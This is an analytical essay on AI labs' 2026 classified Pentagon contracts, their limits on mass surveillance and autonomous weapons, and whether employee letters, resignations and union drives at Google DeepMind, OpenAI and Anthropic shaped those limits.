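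The contract records that The Intercept obtained are consistent with that demand. The disputed version of OpenAI's contract defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", and it lists testing and refining them among OpenAI's deliverables. The reporters had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing in the release was labeled a draft. But OpenAI says this version is a draft, and the records office could easily have sent the wrong file.

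On February 28 OpenAI wrote that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. This is consistent with its account that it turned the Pentagon down, but also with a compromise in which the model refused less and the classifiers around it blocked more. People outside the company can't tell which requests the model still refuses, which is most of what there is to know about a military model's safeguards.

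A cleared engineer working inside a military command may know what a search is for, and so may recognize surveillance in a prompt that looks harmless to software. But the engineer has to be there to see it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026), more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had adopted GenAI.mil, the portal through which the department planned to offer the models in its May agreements. Even if only a small fraction of them use classified systems, a team of engineers could watch very little of the work.

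The redacted "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's contract may give these engineers real powers. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received about Google and xAI, but this comparison is limited because the government hadn't yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

The best evidence on detection so far comes from Anthropic, and it is discouraging. On the first day of the Iran war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, he said he didn't know. Such a use might not have crossed either red line, but if a company can't find out whether its model was used in an attack, it can't find out how the model was used.

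Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that "layers of opacity" will severely hinder anyone trying to understand the effects of AI in war.

If a lab discovered a breach, its last resort would be to end the contract, which OpenAI says it could do. But Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful while agencies phased out Claude, and the company has said the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters. In September an appeals court upheld one of the two designations. An executive at OpenAI or Google who found a breach would have to weigh these risks before canceling, which makes the right to terminate a weaker safeguard than it was in January.

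Some critics therefore object to setting these limits through contracts or filters. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, is worried that private companies get to decide how to constrain a state's use of force. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, thinks people shouldn't have to trust the labs or the spy agencies to be safe. Congress could write the limits into law, but Axios reported in April that it was far from doing so.

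### Whether the limits were concessions to staff

If employees won a limit, it should have appeared after they asked for it, and the company should have had few other reasons to include it. Hardly any of the limits in the table meet both conditions.

Anthropic's limits came before any known staff protest. The court found that the company's terms for the Pentagon had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare "at all times". The company's leaders also had their own reasons for the limits. Amodei had argued for limits on both uses in his January essay, and he told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

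Anthropic's court filings are an imperfect guide to its motives. The company was claiming that the government had punished it for its views, which gave it a strong reason to present the limits as matters of conviction. Its appeal brief began the background section with its mission to advance AI safety (Anthropic, 2026). But Amodei had given the Pentagon the same explanation by email months before anyone sued.

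Staff may still have helped keep the two limits in place once the Pentagon attacked them, because Amodei reportedly risked alienating a core group of employees if he gave in. But any fear of alienating staff evidently didn't extend to the rest of the policy, since Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions for the Pentagon, and no employee is known to have objected.

It is harder to judge whether staff won OpenAI's limits. Its February contract covered the two uses named in the solidarity letter. In his leaked memo, Amodei claimed that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees", while Anthropic "actually cared about preventing abuses" (NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal*). If he was right, OpenAI's staff won contract wording that was chosen to calm them.

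Amodei is a poor source on this point. He ran OpenAI's main rival, was writing within hours of being blacklisted, and had no inside knowledge of Altman's reasons. His claim is plausible mainly because Altman spent much of that week trying to reassure employees, many of whom wanted what the contract appeared to offer.

At least one of OpenAI's limits has little to do with the letter. Its third red line, against high-stakes automated decisions, wasn't among the signers' requests or Anthropic's limits. OpenAI's 2023 usage policy had already prohibited "high risk government decision-making", so this red line looks like an existing company rule carried into the contract. OpenAI also says it initially stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, which suggests that it worried about reliability before the letter. Employee pressure isn't needed to explain the clauses that merely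 restate the law, because any supplier's lawyers would want a customer to promise to obey the law when the supplier might share the blame for a violation.

The March 2 amendment is the change most likely to have been a concession to staff. It came after a weekend of public criticism from employees, and Altman wrote his explanation of it for staff before posting it publicly. Brown wrote that it had become clear over the weekend that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, and that the new wording addressed this. So at least one researcher wanted roughly what the company then obtained. But customers were also canceling their accounts and switching to Claude, and The Decoder credits employees and customers together with getting OpenAI's attention.

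The Pentagon also had to agree to the change. It accepted OpenAI's clause on commercially acquired data, though by Amodei's account it had pressed Anthropic days earlier to delete a phrase about analyzing bulk acquired data. It may have given way because it needed a replacement for Claude and had attracted a lot of bad publicity. Or it may have preferred OpenAI's wording, which covers "deliberate" tracking and might leave room for the bulk analysis that Anthropic's phrase was meant to prevent. If so, the staff and customers who forced the change got less than Anthropic had been holding out for.

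At Google, the April letter came too late to affect the contract. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that the parties signed at 4 p.m. on the Monday that employees sent it. The February letter to Jeff Dean is more likely to have had an influence, because it named both of the uses that later appeared in the clause. But Anthropic's dispute had made those uses so well known by April that anyone drafting an AI contract with the Pentagon would have thought of them. The February signers had also asked Google to rule out both uses, and the clause says only that they "should not" occur, which doesn't prohibit them.

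The clause did give managers something to tell employees. The day after the signing, Kent Walker wrote to staff that Google supports the consensus that current AI tools aren't appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, according to Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. He didn't directly confirm the contract's existence. This looks more like reputation management than a concession, though the two can be hard to distinguish when the audience includes employees.

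Google's withdrawal from the drone swarm contest had more practical effect than the clause because the company gave up work. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, so some employees may have influenced the decision through their jobs rather than a petition. Meta's remaining ban on military use dates from 2023, and no staff campaign for it is known, so there is no evidence that employees won it.

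Comparing OpenAI with Google also counts against the idea that the number of protesters determined the result. Far more people signed letters at Google, yet Google's clause is much weaker. The participation rate was probably higher at OpenAI, so staff pressure could still explain some of the difference. But OpenAI was negotiating while the Pentagon urgently needed a substitute for Claude, and OpenAI was losing paying customers because of the deal. By the time Google signed, the Pentagon had already secured OpenAI and xAI and could more easily have done without Google.

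## What changed in the workforce since 2018

A much smaller share of Google's workforce signed the protest letters of 2026 than signed the 2018 petition against Project Maven. Nearly 4,000 people signed the Maven petition when Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed roughly 85,000, or about 4.7%. Alphabet (2026) reported 194,668 employees at the end of March 2026. By The Next Web's count, about 800 Google employees signed the February letter supporting Anthropic, or 0.4%. The April letter against classified work had just over 600 signers when Google signed its contract, or 0.3%. A week later it had around a thousand, or 0.5%, according to a DeepMind researcher quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

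Even by the highest of these counts, the share of employees who signed fell to about a ninth of its 2018 level, because a quarter as many people signed and the company was 2.3 times as large. If 4,000 people had signed the April letter, the share would still have dropped to about 2%.

### Counting only AI staff

Participation looks very different among the people who build the models. An org chart from The Information put Google DeepMind at 5,600 employees in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years before. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 4,013 for March 2026. About 250 people signed the private letter to Jeff Dean, which would be 4% to 6% of DeepMind's staff, but the true rate was somewhat lower because some signers worked in Google's separate research division.

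Staff also staged a sizable protest during the supposedly quiet period. TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop AI Military Contracts* (2024) reported that nearly 200 employees, between 4% and 8% of DeepMind depending on how much the company had grown by then, signed a letter.

| Protest | Signers | Headcount | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | nearly 4,000 | 85,000 (Alphabet) | about 4.7% |
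| DeepMind letter, 2024 | nearly 200 | 2,500–5,600 (DeepMind) | 4–8% |
| Solidarity letter, Google signers, February 2026 | about 800 | 194,668 (Alphabet) | 0.4% |
| Letter to Dean, February 2026 | about 250 | 4,013–5,600 (DeepMind) | at most 4–6% |
| Letter to Pichai, late April 2026 | just over 600 | 194,668 (Alphabet) | 0.3% |
| The same letter, early May 2026 | about 1,000 | 194,668 (Alphabet) | 0.5% |

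Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) says that signers of the April letter came from Google Cloud as well as DeepMind. If half of those who had signed by early May worked at DeepMind, they would make up about 9% of its staff, and the other half would make up under 0.3% of staff in the rest of Alphabet. If all of them worked at DeepMind, the share there would be 18%.

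DeepMind's staff in 2026 were probably about as willing to sign as Google's staff as a whole had been in 2018. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the Maven signers by division, so it's impossible to tell whether AI researchers in particular have become more or less willing. Most of the decline was among Google's other staff, such as those working on search, advertising or phones.

There is no headcount for OpenAI as reliable as the one for Google. About 100 OpenAI employees signed the solidarity letter. That would be 2% of a staff of 5,000, and the share would be as low as Google's only if OpenAI had about 24,000 employees.

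### What the counts miss

Some of these people might not have signed a letter that printed every name. When the solidarity letter had a little over 450 signatures, about half the signers were publicly anonymous, according to Engadget. If that share held and none of the anonymous signers would have signed openly, only about 400 Google employees, or 0.2%, would have signed. Lee (2026) describes the letter as open to current and former employees, but Engadget says all the signers were current employees.

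The 2026 rates are too low for another reason. Nolan's source at DeepMind said that some colleagues couldn't have signed the April letter because they didn't know about it. Many hadn't heard about the contract either. The letter gained about 400 signatures in the week after the news broke, even though the contract was already signed, which suggests that at least some people hadn't known about it.

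Leaks affect the comparison even more. Outsiders first learned of the 2024 letter, the letter to Dean and the OpenAI forum debate because someone talked to reporters. Similar objections at Anthropic or Meta may never have leaked.

### Whether staff changed their minds

If rivalry with China changed employees' minds, we would expect them to accept defense work in general and object mainly to particular terms. Much of what happened at the labs fits that. In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* quotes the Maven signers' statement that Google "should not be in the business of war". The signers of the solidarity letter, by contrast, asked for two limits. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Gold likewise complained about how the company had made its deal, not about supporting the government.

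Organizers choose modest demands to attract more signatures, so a letter doesn't reliably show what each signer believes. The argument doesn't seem to have convinced the DeepMind staff who wanted to refuse all classified work, or the unionizing workers in London. A British or Italian engineer has less reason than an American to feel reassured by American military superiority. But British law gives the London staff a route to union recognition, so their nationality may have little to do with their organizing.

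There is little evidence that the war in Ukraine made employees more sympathetic to military AI. The invasion of February 2022 could have increased support, especially for systems that shoot down drones and missiles, by making military AI look more like a means of defense. Two of the best-known objectors, Alex Turner and Alex Irpan, do accept missile defense, but neither is known to have credited the war for this, and people could have held the same view in 2018. OpenAI staff also objected to the partnership with Anduril, although it was about defense against drones.

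The war in Gaza pushed other employees toward opposing military work. In These Times reports that organizing against such work at technology companies had gone on for more than five years but grew significantly after Israel's offensive began in 2023. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) attributes much of the impetus for the union campaign to the Israeli military's use of Google's technology. Employees who formed their views of military AI from Ukraine could easily reach different conclusions from those who formed them from Gaza, so the wars of the 2020s don't explain a general move toward acceptance.

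Worry about AI catastrophe might have displaced opposition to war. A person who thinks AI could kill everyone may consider a Pentagon contract a minor issue, or acceptable in exchange for influence over safety. If so, we would expect little protest about military work but plenty about safety at labs where such worries are common.

OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024 without any known open protest. Later that year, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter about the dangers of AI and the confidentiality agreements that kept them from discussing those dangers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they gave few details of what had gone wrong. The thirteen were a small group, but they were willing to criticize the labs publicly and chose to write about something other than military work.

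One current DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's risk to humanity than about contracts with war departments. The employee called Anthropic's staff "Dario-pilled", meaning they follow their chief executive's mission without question. This is a rival's impression, and the employee added that some people at Anthropic are also interested in organizing.

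Some of the most active critics of the contracts in 2026 worked on AI safety, including Turner at Google and Leo Gao and Jasmine Wang at OpenAI. Worrying about catastrophe evidently doesn't prevent someone from caring about surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it seems to have kept people's attention elsewhere until the Pentagon demanded models without the labs' restrictions. That demand raised questions safety researchers already thought about, namely who would control a powerful AI and who would watch it.

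### Newcomers, security officials and reserve officers

The workforce could have become more accepting of defense work without anyone changing their mind, because different people work at the labs now. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, estimates that since 2022 the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

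A workforce that grows by 97% a year is nearly four times as large after two years. At that pace, roughly three-quarters of the researchers and engineers at OpenAI in early 2026 would have joined after it dropped the military ban. At Anthropic, about two-thirds would have joined after the Palantir partnership. At DeepMind, only about a quarter would have joined between the removal of Google's weapons pledge and the classified contract. These figures are rough because growth wasn't steady, and they would be higher if they included people hired to replace staff who left.

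Newcomers knew, or could have known, that their employer worked with the military, which may have made them less likely to protest. The labs with the most newcomers were mostly the quietest. Anthropic's staff are not known to have protested at all, while DeepMind's protested most often. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that AI developers hadn't expected to work at a defense contractor "as suddenly they are". A former DeepMind engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab.

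But three labs are too few to prove much, and Anthropic's management gave its staff the least to protest about in 2026. The protesters also included newer employees such as Sofia Liguori, who resigned in October and had joined DeepMind only in 2023. She joined before Google withdrew its pledge, though, so length of service may matter less than whether a company changed the terms after people arrived.

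Workforce growth explains less of the drop in petition signatures at Google as a whole. The company has added roughly 110,000 people since 2018, but even if none of them would sign a petition, the 85,000 who were already there could have produced 4,000 signatures again. They didn't, although many of them have presumably left.

The labs also hired people from the national security agencies. Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, who spoke for OpenAI about its classified deal, had both held senior jobs at the Pentagon. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. No lab is known to have published how many such people it employs, but they are probably too few to change the number of signatures much.

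OpenAI was much less calm in 2026 than in 2024, so these hires do not seem to have made the staff as a whole more comfortable with the military. They probably influenced management more, since someone who has worked at the Pentagon can find customers there, negotiate with its lawyers and make the work seem ordinary to other executives. Management could also have them answer employees' questions about surveillance law with apparent authority, though Mulligan's answer about commercial data was wrong.

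In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. An employee who saw a senior executive put on a uniform could reasonably conclude that criticizing the Army wouldn't help their career, so the commissions probably made staff at Meta and OpenAI more cautious.

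There is little sign that the executives' military commissions quieted staff. Meta's staff were already quiet about defense work, and OpenAI's held their largest protest on the subject eight months after the commissions. The commissions are better evidence of what executives had come to regard as normal. The executives knew their appointments would be public and evidently didn't expect a staff revolt that would make them regret accepting.

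### Layoffs and dismissals

Laura Nolan told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' influence, and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. If fear of losing a job keeps people quiet, the staff who are easiest to replace should protest least. This fits Google, where DeepMind hasn't had layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn, and participation there was many times higher than in the rest of the company.

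Despite layoffs at Google, Alphabet added about 9,000 employees in the year to March 2026. Workers can still fear for their own jobs while the company hires others. But employers were cutting jobs throughout the period, so layoffs don't explain why protest increased in 2026.

Google also showed that it would fire protesters. In April 2024 it fired 28 employees after sit-ins at its offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. It later fired more, and the organizers put the total at about 50. Google said employees had disrupted work and kept colleagues out of their workspaces. The organizers said some of those fired hadn't taken part. That October, Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr a day after he organized a vigil on its campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza, In These Times reports.

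Dismissals like these should discourage sit-ins more than letters, and that is roughly what happened. Nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter that same year, and Google isn't known to have fired anyone for signing one. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that he ruled out sit-ins and strikes in early 2026 because he thought executives had prepared the company against them.

In October 2026, Liguori told the BBC that Google employees felt watched and feared retaliation and damage to their careers. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC report, also includes Google's reply that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. These accounts may both be true, because employees can fear a punishment that company policy forbids. The firings of 2024 would have made that fear reasonable even for employees who had no intention of joining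 a disruptive protest.

Google also made it harder for protesters to find each other. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. This should reduce participation most in a company of nearly 200,000 people, where a phone engineer has no other way to hear from someone at DeepMind, and much less within one division whose staff share a discussion channel. This explanation fits the participation rates better than any of the others. It might also explain part of the difference between Google and OpenAI.

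### Shares and confidentiality clauses

Employees with valuable shares have a lot to lose if they quit or get fired. *The Thing About Cowardice* (Brock, 2026) describes private messages to Brock from people in Silicon Valley who agree with his criticism of President Trump and the industry but won't say so publicly because of their jobs or equity. These messages show that some people stay silent for this reason, although people who choose to write to a critic aren't typical.

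Stock wealth could explain why few employees resigned, but not why protest grew between 2024 and 2026, when the leading labs' shares became more valuable. Wealth can also make people braver. Turner thought Dean could afford to leave Google partly because he was already rich. Equity probably matters most for employees who have been promised a fortune but don't have it yet.

Confidentiality duties probably have different effects at different labs. Liguori's DeepMind contract barred her for life from disparaging the company, and she told Steinhorn she had found nothing as restrictive at any other frontier lab. DeepMind is now considering amending such contracts retroactively. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms for most former employees in May 2024, after the terms became public.

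These clauses more plausibly limit what people tell outsiders, especially after they leave, than account for most of the quiet. If they were the main cause, OpenAI's staff should have become more outspoken than DeepMind's by the end of 2024. But the OpenAI employees who criticized the Anduril partnership that December did so on internal forums, while the DeepMind staff with the harsher contracts had already organized a letter. The clauses also make any explanation of the quiet harder to test, because the people who know most about a lab may not be allowed to talk about it.

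### Scarce researchers and plentiful suppliers

AI researchers should have more leverage now than Google's engineers had in 2018, because labs compete hard to hire them. Zeki estimates that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Steinhorn's sources said attrition is a major worry for the company.

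Researchers can change jobs easily, so they could be expected to protest more than other staff, and they did. But they can also leave quietly instead. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% moved to companies that had also sought defense work. Some may have chosen Anthropic because it had refused the Pentagon's terms, but the employees interviewed for the article that reported these figures talked about money, morale and Google's position in the AI race. Most of these departures were probably not protests, and executives had little reason to treat them as protests.

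Researchers who threaten to leave have little leverage unless they act together or are individually important. Nobody known to have left over the contract to supply Gemini to the Pentagon was essential to fulfilling it.

Employees' leverage also has to be compared with what the company would lose by giving in. Executives have a financial reason to refuse a contract if C > V + P, where C is the cost employees can impose, V is the value of the contract and any work that might follow, and P is the punishment the government might inflict for refusing.

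In 2018, the Maven contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web, and the government didn't threaten to blacklist Google for leaving. By 2026, the Pentagon's annual budget for AI and autonomy was $13.4 billion, and Anthropic's experience had shown what the penalty for refusing might look like. Employees could therefore have as much power as in 2018 and still lose. These changes best explain why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026. They are less useful for explaining how many people signed, unless employees had concluded that they would probably lose and didn't bother.

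Staff have another reason not to protest, which is that rival suppliers can take work their employer refuses. This was already true to some extent in 2018, since Palantir took over Maven after Google left, but by May 2026 the Pentagon had eight suppliers for its classified networks. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that smaller companies wanted the work too, and that generals and investors were calling defense AI startups after the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

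If staff protest depends on how many suppliers the Pentagon has, it should be strongest when there are few and weaken as more become available. The large joint letter came in February, when a refusal by both Google and OpenAI would have caused the Pentagon difficulty, and no letter of that size is known after the May agreements. But the April letter was still attracting signatures after Google, OpenAI and xAI had all signed with the Pentagon, and people resigned as late as October. For someone like Liguori, who didn't want her own work to help kill people, it made little difference whether another company would do the work instead.

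### Why protest returned in 2026

The slow changes can't explain such a sudden increase. The labs didn't replace their staff between December 2025 and February 2026, and shares, contracts and the rivalry with China were much the same in both months. Something that winter must have prompted existing staff to act.

The Pentagon's ultimatum is the obvious candidate for what changed. It gave employees a deadline, two uses to oppose, and a rival company that had already risked refusing. OpenAI's staff had nothing comparable to organize around in 2024. Employees who had accepted military customers because the labs kept some limits could object without contradicting themselves when the Pentagon demanded that the labs drop those limits. This also explains why so many of them asked for the two limits rather than an end to defense work.

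The ultimatum also made it safer for employees to speak out. Sam Altman and Jeff Dean publicly supported some of the same limits as the signers, so an employee who signed was agreeing with senior people. Staff also had more leverage than before, because the Pentagon was about to lose the only model on its classified networks. Fewer people would probably have signed the solidarity letter if any one of these conditions had been missing, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

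Domestic politics also mattered to some of the organizers. Turner's campaign, for example, started with Google's work for immigration agencies. To employees who distrusted the Trump administration, "any lawful use" would have sounded worse coming from it in February 2026 than from another government.

After Google signed the contract, fewer people could hope to stop it by writing to Pichai, and the remaining objectors turned to union organizing or left. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC as saying it had spoken to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were resigning.

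### Silenced or persuaded

People who think workers were silenced can point to a change in how Google treats protest. In January 2017, as many as 2,000 employees walked out against Trump's ban on travelers from seven mostly Muslim countries, and Brock recalls that Pichai and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin spoke to the crowd. By 2024 the company was firing people for sit-ins. A third of the April signers hid their names for fear of retaliation, and Turner recruited his signers in private. It seems wrong to count workers' silence as consent when the labs' own rules discourage them from speaking.

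Those who think workers were persuaded also have good evidence. Boaz Barak at OpenAI and Evan Hubinger at Anthropic defended defense work under their own names and gave reasons, though they didn't need to say anything. The solidarity letter's modest demands are consistent with this view. Even In These Times, which strongly supports the protesters, calls them a small fraction of the workforce. It would be condescending to assume that everyone who disagrees with the protesters is afraid.

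The February letter let people hide their names from the public, and 0.4% of Google's employees signed. This suggests that fear alone wasn't hiding a large opposition, but signers still had to identify themselves to organizers they may not have known, and some colleagues never heard of these campaigns. At DeepMind, the employees who are hardest to fire were far more critical than others, which suggests that persuasion alone doesn't explain the limited opposition. But they had lost a specific promise about weapons and were building the models in question, which could also explain their criticism.

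The evidence that staff were silenced is therefore stronger at Google than elsewhere. At Anthropic, persuasion and hiring probably explain more, since many people joined because they trusted its founders. OpenAI's staff seem to have accepted defense work in principle while feeling free to criticize a particular deal, at least once many colleagues were doing so.

A third possibility is that people still object but have given up without anyone having to silence them. Nolan's DeepMind source suspected that Google was hoping "people have moved on and this is the new normal".

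A secret ballot would be much better evidence than any of these letters, and DeepMind's London staff may soon get one. On November 12, 2026, the two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a vote. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that about 1,000 people could vote and that the result would legally bind Google. A union official said management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

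The organizers told Steinhorn they hope more than half of the office, which she puts at 1,200 people, will vote. DeepMind's legal position is that a union could negotiate only over matters like hours and holiday pay, not over which projects people work on. Redwine and Tan, who have both organized technology workers, argue in *The Perils of Delayed Conflict* (2026) that seeking formal recognition is a poor fit for many tech workplaces because the process grew out of a desire for labor peace.

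The ballot would at least have a known electorate, and nobody would have to reveal their vote to a manager or an organizer. But staff would be voting on whether they want a union. They could vote yes for job security while supporting the Pentagon contract, or vote no despite hating it.
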